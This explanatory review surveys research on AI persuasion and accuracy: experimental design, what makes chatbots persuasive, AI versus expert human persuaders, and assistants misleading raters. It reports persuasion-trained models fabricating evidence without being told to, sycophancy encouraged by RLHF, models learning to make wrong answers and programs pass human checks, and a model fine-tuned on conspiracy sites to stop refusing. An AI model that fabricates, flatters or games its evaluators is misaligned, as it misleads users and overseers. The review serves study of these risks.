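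Most participants are paid volunteers, and some now use AI to write their answers. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, surveyed 250 people and found that the share of AI-assisted responses ranged from under 10 per cent on Prolific, a recruitment site popular with researchers, to over 80 per cent on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. AI use especially undermines tests of transfer, because a participant could paste the question into a chatbot and get full marks.

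Xu and Malkin found nobody using an AI agent to complete the whole survey, but such agents exist. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites a study by Çelebi, Exley and colleagues in which 98 per cent of Prolific respondents passed a video check, compared with 17 per cent of AI agents. That is reassuring for now, but *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* (2026) warns that the problem is getting harder to contain. Even attentive, honest volunteers chose to take part, and people who would not may respond differently.

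Asking people whether they learned something is a poor substitute for testing them. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with people feeling they had learned a lot. Similar doubts apply to asking people how far a conversation changed their minds, as Carrillo and colleagues did, because people may answer an easier question, such as how much they liked the arguments.

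Researchers often use a language model to label or fact-check conversations, because there are too many for people to read. Jones and colleagues had GPT-5.5 look for false and misleading statements in 3,563 conversations. It agreed with human raters about as well as they agreed with each other. But the two human raters' agreement on misleading statements was only 0.36, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Fact-checking one claim at a time can also miss what a chatbot leaves out, such as the four towns where shops did badly.

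Checking only the final answer has the opposite weakness. One question in these experiments asked which would be smoother, a billiard ball or the Earth shrunk to the same size. Several times the AI argued for the correct answer but gave the wrong height for the shrunken Mount Everest, for example 0.15 millimetres instead of about 0.04. A participant could have chosen the correct answer and still come away believing the wrong height.

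### What random assignment settles

Even if an experiment avoids all these problems and finds that the people who learned most had read the most true claims, that wouldn't show that the claims caused the learning. Curious people ask the chatbot more questions and so read more claims, and they might have done better on the test anyway.

*What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (Fresh and Shin, 2026) describes a hypothetical study in which a rude chatbot talks to a therapist and to an internet troll. The therapist calms the conversation down, while the troll replies with an insult and the conversation escalates. The researchers assigned both people to the same condition, but the two conversations differed because of who the people were, and their personalities may also affect the opinions that the study measures.

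Random assignment does identify the average effect of the assignment itself. Write Y(z) for the outcome a person would have in condition z, and Y(z′) for the outcome the same person would have in condition z′. The effect is

E[Y(z) − Y(z′)]

where E means the average over everyone in the study. Nobody can observe both outcomes for one person, but the difference between the two groups' average outcomes estimates this quantity. It answers only the question of what happens when people get one condition and not the other. Other questions require other things to be random.

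| Effect of interest | What researchers would have to randomise |
|---|---|
| Using one chatbot rather than another | The chatbot, with its prompt and settings |
| The opening message | The opening message |
| A later message | That message, among people with the same conversation so far |
| A feature, such as the number of true claims | The feature, with everything else that matters unchanged |
| The whole conversation | The whole conversation, including the participant's side |

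The last three are hard to achieve. By the fourth turn, hardly any two people will have had the same conversation. Features also tend to occur together, since a reply with more facts is usually longer and may sound more expert. The meaning of a sentence can also depend on what came before it. "I understand your concern" may seem sincere after a respectful exchange and patronising after several dismissive replies.

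Fresh and Shin recommend randomising closer to the question. When Maya asks about shops, software could randomly choose whether the chatbot gives her the figures for one town or for all five. Later differences in what people believe about shops would reflect that choice, at least among people who raised the subject. Researchers could also restrict the chatbot to a fixed set of replies, which makes conversations easier to compare but less realistic. Either way, the chatbot has to stay the same throughout the study, because if it learns from early participants which arguments work, later participants are in effect talking to a different system.

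### Following a belief turn by turn

Another approach is to measure belief during the conversation. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, built PersuasionTrace, an online platform where people rate a proposition from 0 to 100 after each of the persuader's messages. In the standard version, GPT-5 spent four turns arguing for the proposition if the participant's first rating was 50 or lower, and against it otherwise. A control group rated the same kind of proposition but chatted about something else, such as whether dogs are better than cats.

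Moore and colleagues sorted 84 people into groups by the shape of their ratings over time. In one group, 44 people's ratings moved by only about 4 points on average. The other 40 people's ratings moved by about 44 points, mostly early on, and then drifted part of the way back. The overall average of about 23 points describes neither group well. However, the sorting method would have produced groups even if people had varied smoothly, and Moore and colleagues say the groups mainly reflect how far people moved overall.

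They also built a simulated listener around a Bayesian network, a set of beliefs connected by probabilities. For example, if the persuader makes it more likely in the network that short videos reduce attention spans, the proposition "social media are making people stupid" becomes more likely too. At each turn, a language model splits the persuader's message into separate arguments and labels which beliefs each one supports or weakens, and how far it relies on logic, emotion or authority. The program uses these labels to nudge the network's probabilities, and a language model writes the listener's reply.

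Another language model scored how human the listener seemed, out of 100, in 50 conversations of each kind. The network-based listener averaged 81.3, real people 80.0, and two ordinary language models playing the listener about 64. These scores are only weak evidence that the simulation thinks like a person. A stricter test compared the simulations' final beliefs with those of real people who had started from similar beliefs. The network-based listener's average error was 0.143 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.145 for both ordinary models. Moore and colleagues treat this small difference as a pilot result.

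The simulations differed much more when the persuader only repeated that the proposition was true or false. Both ordinary models moved further in response to this repetition than to GPT-5's arguments, while the network-based listener moved less. Training methods like Cheng and You's reward a persuader for moving a simulated listener, so if the listener responds to repetition, the persuader may learn to repeat itself.

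PersuasionTrace has not yet measured learning, because most of its propositions are matters of opinion. With factual claims, researchers could test whether belief rises after true statements and stays the same after false ones. They would still need to randomise the statements, for the reasons Fresh and Shin give. Asking people for a rating after every message may also change the result, since they may stick to a number they have just given. Researchers could measure this effect with a comparison group that gives only a first and a last rating.

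## How is an AI made more persuasive, and what does that do to its accuracy?

In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues tested most of what a developer or campaigner can change about a persuasive chatbot. They varied the model's size, training, instructions and knowledge of the user. The three experiments had 76,977 participants in the United Kingdom, counting people each time they took part. Nineteen language models argued for positions on 707 political issues, and software checked 466,769 of their factual claims. Several of the changes that made chatbots more persuasive also made them less accurate, which raises the question of whether the false claims persuaded people.

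### Larger models

The researchers measured a model's scale by its compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in its initial training on general text. They gave a group of open models, which anyone can download and retrain, the same further training on 100,000 ordinary conversations, so that the models differed mainly in scale. The smallest, Qwen1.5-0.5B, moved people by about 1 point. Llama-3.1-405B, with about 5,000 times as much compute, moved them by about 9 points. On average, each tenfold increase in compute added 1.8 points, or 1.6 when the researchers included commercial models.

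Among the commercial models alone, scale made no clear difference. The March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved people by 11.8 points, while GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok-3, which are probably much larger, moved them by 10.5 and 9.1. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o moved them by only 8.6. The two versions of GPT-4o are presumably the same size, but across all conditions in the third experiment the newer one was 3.5 points more persuasive, which is more than the 3.2 points the researchers would expect from a hundred times as much compute. The newer version's advantage probably comes from post-training, the further training that turns a raw model into a usable chatbot, but outsiders don't know what OpenAI changed.

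### Learning from successful conversations

Hackenburg and colleagues also tried post-training aimed directly at persuasion. Their first method, fine-tuning open models on the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment, added 0.3 points, too little to distinguish from zero.

The second method used a reward model, a version of GPT-4o trained on 56,283 conversations to predict, from the conversation so far, how persuasive the whole conversation would be. At each turn, the reward model scored at least 12 candidate replies, and the user saw only the one with the highest score. When Maya objected that her mother cannot walk far, one candidate might have described the exemption for disabled drivers while another changed the subject. The reward model would have given the higher score to whichever kind of reply had been more persuasive in earlier conversations.

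Using a reward model to pick the best of several candidate replies added 2.3 points to the open models' average effect of 7.3. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, went from 5.9 points to 9.0, about level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only 0.6 points. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models' replies were too alike to give the reward model much choice. If candidates' scores follow a bell curve, the best of 12 is on average about 1.6 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 20 about 1.9. Generating more candidates therefore helps only a little, but doubling the spread of their scores doubles the expected gain in score.

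Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, did find that fine-tuning made a model more persuasive. Their 835 American participants read short texts on ten political issues. Texts from a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained on persuasive arguments changed attitudes by 0.30 standard deviations more than texts from the same model before that training. But the researchers had already trained the model on conspiracy websites to stop it refusing requests to be persuasive, so some of the gain may have come from teaching it to write a normal argument again. The open models in the British study could already hold an ordinary conversation, so they had less to gain.

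### Instructions and personal data

In each conversation, Hackenburg and colleagues gave the model one of eight randomly chosen prompts. The table shows how much more persuasive each prompt was than the basic prompt, averaged over all experiments, and how many fact-checkable claims the model made with it in the third experiment.

| Prompt | Instruction to the model | Difference in persuasion (points) | Claims per conversation |
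|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Present many facts and much evidence | +2.3 | 21.8 |
| Mixed | Choose freely among the other strategies | +1.4 | 12.4 |
| Debate | Use techniques from parliamentary debates | +1.3 | 12.8 |
| Norms | Show that other people agree | 0.0 | 12.0 |
| Basic | Be as persuasive as possible | – | 4.3 |
| Storytelling | Tell personal stories | 0.0 | 6.9 |
| Moral reframing | Appeal to the listener's own values | −0.8 | 2.1 |
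| Deep canvassing | Draw out the listener's views before arguing | −1.5 | 2.4 |

The information prompt moved people by 10.6 points in total, compared with 8.3 for the basic prompt. Deep canvassing did worst. Human campaigners might do better with it, since people may not believe that a chatbot is really listening.

Personalisation mattered much less than many people had feared. The researchers tried putting the participant's first rating and reasons into the prompt. They also fine-tuned chatbots and trained reward models with details such as age, education and party. On average, personal data added 0.4 points to an effect of 8.5, and no method added more than 1 point. But the comparison measures only the benefit of having the information beforehand, because a chatbot without it could still respond to whatever people typed. Maya's chatbot, for example, learned about her mother when Maya mentioned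 her.

### Do more claims persuade more people?

Prompts that produced more claims tended to be more persuasive. The correlation between claim density and persuasion across prompts was 0.77, although the 95 per cent interval runs from 0.09 to 0.99. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted the AI's output in their 2026 experiments, its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and its persuasiveness fell to the level of the human experts.

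The number of claims doesn't fully explain persuasiveness. In the third experiment of 2025, the norms prompt produced nearly three times as many claims as the basic prompt but was 0.9 points less persuasive. In the open models, the reward model increased persuasion by 2.3 points but added only 1.15 claims per conversation. If the rate of 0.3 points per claim applies here, the added claims account for about 0.35 points, and most of the gain came from something else, perhaps more relevant claims or better answers to objections.

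Tests of newer models raise further doubts about asking for information. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested the same information prompt on seven models in two experiments with 19,145 participants. The chatbots argued about a $15 minimum wage and about whether illegal immigrants should pay the lower college fees that state residents pay. The researchers measured the share of people on the chatbot's side, so an effect of 10 points here means that 10 more people in every 100 ended up on that side.

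The table gives the results of the second experiment, from November 2025.

| Model | Effect with a plain prompt (points) | Effect with the information prompt (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

On average across the models, the information prompt did not increase persuasiveness. The best-supported difference between models is that it made OpenAI's less persuasive, since GPT-4.1 also dropped from 17.1 to 12.7 points in the first experiment. The gains for Claude and Grok are less certain because both were below 1 point in that experiment. Yet in the British study, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was among the models that benefited most from the prompt. Developers therefore can't assume that an instruction that makes one model more persuasive will do the same for its successor.

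To look for an explanation, Chen and colleagues had a language model rate 4,790 conversations for their use of ten strategies. How prominently a chatbot used sources and numbers was unrelated to how much people's views changed. This doesn't directly contradict the British results, because the ratings measured prominence rather than the number of claims. Views changed most when the chatbot suggested taking action, such as signing a petition, and GPT-5 did this unusually often with the plain prompt. But a chatbot may suggest a petition because the person has already changed their mind, so the suggestion may not have caused the change.

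### Where accuracy fell

Hackenburg and colleagues had a version of GPT-4o with web search score each claim from 0 to 100, and counted claims scoring above 50 as accurate. By that standard, 81 per cent were accurate. The information prompt lowered this share for every commercial model in the third experiment. In each cell below, the first number is for the other seven prompts together and the second is for the information prompt.

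| Model | Claims per conversation | Accurate claims (per cent) | Persuasive effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 2.9 → 10.9 | 90 → 84 | 8.5 → 10.4 |
| GPT-4.5 | 8.3 → 22.3 | 82 → 72 | 10.5 → 15.5 |
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 9.4 → 27.8 | 78 → 62 | 11.8 → 15.4 |
| Grok-3 | 13.0 → 35.3 | 73 → 45 | 9.0 → 11.8 |

Participants also rated how far they agreed that they had learned a lot. With the information prompt, this rating rose from 66 to 75 out of 100 for Grok-3 and from 71 to 80 for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, even though both models' claims became less accurate. Fewer than half of Grok-3's claims were accurate with this prompt. Some people may still have learned more true facts, because the number of accurate claims also rose.

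The researchers also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive options. They used machine learning to predict which conditions would persuade most, and examined the 500 conversations with the highest predictions. These conversations moved people by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average conversation, and moved those who had initially disagreed by 26.1 points. They contained 22.5 claims on average, of which 30 per cent were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16 per cent in the average conversation. Multiplying these averages suggests that a typical participant read roughly 16 accurate claims and 7 inaccurate ones, instead of about 5 and 1.

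Models sometimes became more persuasive without becoming less accurate. Among the open models with identical further training, each tenfold increase in compute raised the share of accurate claims by about 5 percentage points, and persuasion rose as well. Fine-tuning on successful conversations raised accuracy by 4.9 percentage points without a clear effect on persuasion. The reward model lowered accuracy by 2.2 percentage points in the open models, but had no clear effect on it in the commercial ones. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o, however, was 12.5 percentage points less accurate than the August 2024 version.

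The accuracy scores are uncertain. They correlated at 0.84 with the average scores of two professional fact-checkers, but the 198 messages in that comparison all came from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. It is less clear whether the software judged Grok-3's claims equally well. An obscure true figure may also be harder to confirm by web search than a familiar one. If so, part of the apparent fall in accuracy under the information prompt could be due to the claims being harder to check.

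### Did the false claims do the persuading?

One possible explanation is that optimising a chatbot to persuade might also favour invention, because a chatbot that invents a figure can choose the most convincing one. Alternatively, the chatbot may run out of true claims. There are only so many well-documented facts about road charges in small towns, and a chatbot that has to keep producing facts for Maya may start to guess, in which case the false claims would be a by-product of having to supply so many.

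The figures for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o fit the second explanation. It made about 7 accurate and 2 inaccurate claims per conversation with the other prompts, and about 17 accurate and 11 inaccurate claims with the information prompt. Only a little over half of the extra claims were accurate. But the information prompt may have changed which claims the chatbot made as well as how many, so these figures don't rule out the first explanation.

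Hackenburg and colleagues tested the first explanation by telling Llama-3.1-405B to use fabricated information. The share of accurate claims fell by 2.5 percentage points, and persuasion fell by 0.7 points, which could be chance. This is weak evidence because the instruction hardly changed the chatbot's accuracy. The information prompt in that experiment averaged about nine claims per conversation. At that rate, the instruction added roughly one false claim every four conversations. Even if false claims were very persuasive, the effect of so few would be hard to detect.

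They also compared the average results of all the experimental conditions, using an equation of the form

change in attitude = b × (all claims) + c × (inaccurate claims) + a constant

Inaccurate claims were not associated with significantly more persuasion than accurate ones in any of the experiments. In the third experiment, an accurate claim was associated with 0.31 points more persuasion and an inaccurate one with almost none, a difference of 0.30 points.

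Some models make more errors and also write less convincingly, which lowers c, so we can't conclude from it that people ignored the false claims. In the first part of the first experiment, which included many small models, the equation implies that each inaccurate claim reduced persuasion by more than 2 points. This is more likely because the small models wrote poorly than because people caught their errors.

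The researchers assigned prompts at random, so we know that the information prompt both increased persuasion and reduced accuracy. We don't know whether the chatbots would have persuaded as many people if all the extra claims had been true. Experiments that restrict a chatbot to true claims test this more directly.

### Rewarding belief change alone

A reward model that picks among 12 replies can only select falsehoods that the chatbot has already written. Reinforcement learning can introduce new ones, because it changes what the chatbot writes. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train two small Qwen models as prosecutors in historical cases from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence. A second language model played the juror and reported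 its probability of convicting after each of three messages. Apart from a small bonus for correct formatting, the prosecutor's reward was the increase in that probability.

When the juror started at 10 per cent, training increased the smaller model's average gain from 49 percentage points to 86. The number of fabricated claims, meaning those with no basis in the list of evidence, rose from about one per case to more than six, although no one had told the model to lie. Both models also fabricated more when they played a house seller or a nutritionist, roles they had not trained in.

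In this setting, optimisation did favour falsehood. Fabrication was among the strategies most closely associated with conviction, although logical arguments also did well. But the list of evidence was fixed, so true claims could run out here too, and the experiment doesn't fully separate the two explanations. The juror was also a language model. A person might have been more suspicious of new evidence, which could weaken the incentive to fabricate.

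Some of the fabrication may not have been deliberate. Wei and colleagues gave the models fabricated claims from different stages of training and asked whether each claim was a fact about the case. The more heavily trained versions accepted more of the same claims as true. All versions made more mistakes when the question came in the middle of the prosecutor's argument than when it came on its own.

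Teaching the models to recognise fabrications made their recognition almost perfect, but they still used about as many forbidden strategies as before, including fabrication, misrepresentation and pressure. Listing these strategies in the prompt helped at first, but the benefit faded with further training.

Subtracting points from the reward for each forbidden strategy worked better. It reduced the smaller model's use of these strategies by 57 per cent, but the model's persuasiveness improved by only 27 per cent, compared with about 75 per cent in the original training. When the researchers first fine-tuned the model on honest examples written by GPT-5.4-mini and then applied the same penalty, its use of forbidden strategies fell by 72 per cent and its persuasiveness rose by 31 per cent. In both models, the penalty reduced pressure on the juror more than it reduced fabrication and other distortions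 of the evidence.

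## Why does AI out-persuade expert humans, and do listeners notice false claims?

The 2025 study compared chatbots with one another. In their 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with people who persuade others for a living or in competitions, and the AI was more persuasive by several points. Its lead seems to come largely from fitting far more factual claims into a conversation than a person has time to type. Someone given that many claims could learn more or come to believe more falsehoods, so it matters whether listeners can tell which claims are false.

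### AI against trained persuaders

Paid volunteers each discussed one of ten British policies, such as keeping the monarchy or raising the state pension age, in typed conversations. These typically lasted six turns and 14 minutes. Each volunteer talked with either a person or one of six models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and every model had the information prompt. On average, AI moved people 12.9 points further than a neutral chat did. The table shows how four groups of human persuaders compared.

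| Persuaders | Pay | Preparation | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary volunteers | £12 an hour, £10 bonus for the top tenth | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 tournament winners | £24 an hour, about £8 extra per conversation, prizes up to £1,000 | Four days' notice, 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | £30 an hour, about £8.50 extra per conversation, prizes up to £1,000 | Three weeks' notice, 8 hours of paid research, 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
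| 19 professional canvassers | £140 an hour, prizes up to £1,000 | A week's notice | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The tournament winners were the best of 1,154 volunteers who had competed over four rounds. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They also chose the ten policies, voting for those they expected to argue most persuasively. The canvassers worked for a fundraising firm, and a typical one had held about 10,000 conversations with potential donors. (AI also raised more money than canvassers in a separate donation experiment.)

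In the first two studies, more listeners dropped out when their partner was human. The AI was still more persuasive when the researchers assumed the worst case, that the extra people who stayed with it were the ones it had persuaded most.

Group averages could hide a few people who are more persuasive than the AI, so Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a separate effect for each of 275 persuaders. The highest was 9.9 points, 4 points below the AI's effect in those studies. Each estimate is based on only about 13 conversations, so luck can make an average persuader look exceptional. To correct for this, the method pulls each estimate towards the group average, which also makes it less likely that anyone will score higher than the AI. Without the adjustment, 3 of 318 estimates were significantly higher than the AI's (43 debaters took part twice). If everyone had been exactly as persuasive as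 the AI, chance alone would have produced about 16.

The AI led on all ten policies, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. Its lead averaged 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. The people who knew less had more to learn, but they were also less able to tell when a claim was wrong.

The set-up handicapped the human persuaders. To keep out AI-written text, the researchers disabled copying and pasting, and human persuaders couldn't type while they waited for a reply. Even a debater who had done eight hours of research had to write every answer on the spot, whereas a real campaigner could paste in a prepared one. The listeners were also talking to strangers, and someone they already trusted might have persuaded them more. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, calls such set-ups "quite contrived". Linch defines persuasion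 much more broadly, to include building relationships and influencing mass audiences, and guesses that AI's overall ability lies between that of a median person and a median professional.

### Coaching the debaters and slowing the AI

Board-game players have improved by studying AI that can beat them. Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether debaters could do the same by giving 43 of them two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. The debaters could chat with the AI, read its instructions and see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the listener. The tool also showed what the AI would have written at any point in those conversations.

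Afterwards the debaters wrote messages that were 19 per cent longer and made 54 per cent more fact-checkable claims, or roughly 4.6 per conversation instead of 3. But they became only about 1.0 point more persuasive, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.5 to 2.5, so the coaching may have had no effect. The AI's lead did shrink, from 6.0 points in the first study to 4.1 in the second, partly because the AI did slightly worse the second time. (The 4.6 points in the table compare the debaters with the AI's average over three studies.)

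In the first study, debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. The second study also tested a version of the AI limited to a similar speed and length as the debaters. It had to wait about 92 seconds before each reply and average about 51 words.

Models follow word limits only loosely, so the researchers adjusted the limit every day. If E is the debaters' average message length, M is the AI's average so far, and p is the share of the planned conversations already completed, the next day's limit was

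(E − p · M) / (1 − p)

Suppose the target is 51 words and the AI has averaged 61 by the halfway point. The next limit is then (51 − 0.5 × 61) / 0.5 = 41 words, which would bring the overall average back to 51 if the AI kept to it.

Under these restrictions, the AI lost its lead over the coached debaters but still matched them, though they were some of the world's best and had trained against it. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6. The software assigned listeners at random to the fast or the slow AI, so we can be fairly confident that the restrictions caused the drop of about 4 points.

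### How much do the extra claims explain?

Slowing the AI reduced its claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across the human and AI conditions in the first two studies, the logarithm of the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion (R² = 0.89). Because the relationship is logarithmic, going from 5 claims to 10 predicts the same increase in persuasion as going from 20 to 40.

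The pattern also appeared among the human groups alone. In late 2025, Jillian Fisher, a researcher at the University of Washington, said in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that it was an open question why facts made chatbots, but not humans, more persuasive. The new result suggests that facts may help humans too. But there were only four human groups, and they also differed in skill, pay and preparation.

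When Hackenburg and colleagues adjusted for the number of claims and left out the slowed AI, humans were only 0.9 points less persuasive than AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers consider this consistent with claim density accounting for much of the AI's lead.

The slowed AI fits this explanation less well. The number of claims it made fell to about a third, and its effect fell by 4.2 points. If the missing claims caused the whole drop, each doubling of claims adds about 2.6 points. The debaters' extra claims after coaching should then have added about 1.6 points, which is within the uncertainty of the coaching result. But the slowed AI still made about 12 claims to the coached debaters' 4.6. It should have beaten them by about 3.5 points, but it only matched them. Either the debaters got more out of each claim, or something other than the missing claims caused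 part of the 4.2-point drop.

The restrictions changed both the length and the speed of replies, so the experiment can't separate their effects. A 51-word reply may have room to answer only one of Maya's objections, while a 294-word reply can answer several. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) notes that prompting a model to write shorter output can make that output less persuasive. Waiting a minute and a half for each reply is also dull, and listeners rated their enjoyment of the conversation 6.4 points lower.

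The number of claims might also persuade people, regardless of what the claims are. Listeners on Petty and Cacioppo's peripheral route to persuasion would change their views more after 37 claims than after 12, even if they couldn't recall any of them.

AI may also be more persuasive because it sounds more certain. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, had people take a ten-question quiz while a partner argued for the right or the wrong answer to each question. Both the quiz-takers and the human persuaders could earn bonuses. People chose the answer their partner argued for 67.5 per cent of the time when the partner was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 59.9 per cent when it was a human. An analysis of the wording suggested that Claude expressed more conviction. Hackenburg and colleagues' AI may have had the same advantage,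 since a long, immediate reply full of figures probably sounds confident too.

### Why earlier studies found no lead

Earlier studies had, on average, found AI and humans about equally persuasive. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 comparisons from seven studies with 17,422 participants. AI was ahead by 0.02 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.09. That is half a point if people's ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points.

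Results varied across the seven studies much more than chance would explain. In one, *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, GPT-4 with personal data about its opponents was more persuasive in 64.4 per cent of the debates that did not end in a tie. In other studies, humans were more persuasive.

*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) attributes the change since then to newer models and live conversation. The meta-analysis covered models from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Seven of its 12 comparisons used a single written message, and in five of those the message was under 200 words. If AI's lead depends on how much it can say, a short message would remove most of that lead, much as the 51-word limit did. A separate experiment with 4,955 people, *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, also found that GPT-4's written messages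 were about as persuasive as human experts'.

The meta-analysis provides only weak support for this explanation. Before Hölbling and colleagues adjusted for model and topic, whether the study used conversations or single messages made no clear difference. After the adjustment, conversations favoured AI by 0.49 standard deviations more than single messages did. But the adjusted analysis may be unreliable, because it estimated six numbers from 12 results and also implied that GPT-3 models were more persuasive than GPT-4 models.

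### What listeners noticed

Listeners in the 2026 experiments rated their partner after each conversation. When the researchers slowed the AI, ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much people felt they had learned each fell by about 11.8 points. Ratings of how understood people felt fell by 6.8 points, while ratings of how human the AI seemed rose by 7.5. The slowed AI made only a third as many claims, so how much people felt they had learned seems to reflect how much information they received.

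How much people say they learned doesn't seem to reflect whether the information was true, since inaccurate claims were as strongly associated with reported learning as accurate ones. If Maya says she learned a lot about road charges, the chatbot probably told her many things that seemed new, but her answer gives us little reason to think they were true.

Listeners also showed little sign of noticing falsehoods. The correlation between the share of claims that were false and listeners' sense of being lied to was only 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. At that correlation, about 52 of every 100 conversations in the less accurate half would also be in the half where listeners felt most lied to, compared with 50 if the two were unrelated.

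The low correlation doesn't prove that people missed nearly every false claim. Software classified which claims were false, and its mistakes would weaken any correlation. Listeners who spotted a wrong figure might also have taken it for an honest mistake. Similar accuracy among the persuaders is unlikely to explain the low correlation, because some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were much less accurate.

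A more basic limit is that the researchers did not randomise which claims were true, so the results for false claims are only correlations. Two randomised studies are consistent with them, though. In 2025, the information prompt made people feel they had learned more from Grok-3, even though fewer than half of its claims were accurate with that prompt. MIT Media Lab's *Deceptive Reasoning by AI Can Amplify Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) reports that deceptive AI explanations could be more persuasive than accurate ones.

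The psychologist Tom Stafford, quoted in Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters*, is more optimistic. He argues that persuasion by facts is "good news for human reasonableness", because what people can be persuaded of will ultimately depend on what can reasonably be claimed about reality. Listeners did seem to respond to information, but reality limits what they can be persuaded of only if someone catches false claims. If Maya can't tell an invented traffic figure from a real one, the real figures don't limit what a dishonest chatbot can persuade her of.

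Telling people they are talking to an AI may not make them much more careful. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, found that labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. But *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* (2025) reports that people were more critical of arguments when they knew or suspected that an AI was involved.

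Prior knowledge and repeated experience may protect people better. In Liu and colleagues' quiz, people went along with Claude on 88.6 per cent of the questions where it argued for the right answer, but on only 45.7 per cent where it argued for the wrong one, presumably partly because some already knew the answer. For human persuaders, the figures were 85.1 and 35.4 per cent, so Claude's lead was larger when it argued for wrong answers, although right answers also left less room for improvement. Claude became less persuasive as the quiz went on, while the human persuaders did not, which Liu and colleagues attribute to people discovering that Claude was unreliable. The quiz-takers dealt with the same partner on ten questions, whereas Maya had a single conversation about one policy and little chance to learn whether her chatbot was reliable.

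## Can an AI come to influence users without being told to persuade?

Most of the chatbots described so far were instructed or trained to persuade. Ordinary assistants usually aren't, but companies train many of them to earn good ratings from people, who can misjudge how good a reply is. Training can therefore raise ratings either by improving the replies or by making them seem better than they are. In the second case, the assistant influences raters even though nobody asked it to.

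### When the wrong reply scores higher

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the reward model is trained on people's ratings or comparisons of replies, not on changes in their opinions.

Suppose Maya's council runs a chatbot for residents, and she asks whether the exemption for disabled drivers applies when she drives her disabled mother into town. The chatbot could give a plain, correct reply: "No, the disabled person has to be driving." It could also give a wrong but convincing one that tells her yes, cites a numbered paragraph of the council's rules and adds a kind word about her mother.

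The developer shows both replies to 100 raters. Thirty look up the rules and choose the correct reply. The other 70 go by how the replies read, and 56 of them choose the wrong one, which therefore wins by 56 votes to 44. Reward models commonly turn such comparisons into scores with the Bradley–Terry formula,

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

where r_A and r_B are the scores of the two replies. A 56 per cent chance of winning gives the wrong reply a score about 0.24 higher. The correct reply would have won if at least 38 raters had checked.

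A chatbot that has learned the rules could beat both replies by giving the correct answer with the same detail and warmth. If it hasn't learned them, it can raise its score only by sounding more convincing. If it persuaded 90 per cent instead of 80 per cent of the raters who don't check, its wrong answer would get 63 votes.

Real raters have similar weaknesses. Sharma and colleagues found that people were more likely to prefer replies that matched the user's beliefs, according to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026). Training on such preferences encourages sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user regardless of the evidence.

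### Raters who approved wrong answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model can come to mislead people without being asked to. In one task, a small Llama 2 model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, a small coding model wrote programs.

The researchers then paid people to judge the results, with a bonus for being right. Thirty-five freelancers had three minutes for each answer and could consult the story. Ten students had ten minutes for each program and could run their own tests. The last column of the table covers only the cases the model got wrong both before and after RLHF.

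| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs that people judged correct (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, general human preferences | +9.4 | 46.7 → 70.2 |
| Questions, human ratings of similar arguments | +6.0 | 41.0 → 65.1 |
| Programs, the two simplest tests | +14.3 | 29.6 → 47.9 |

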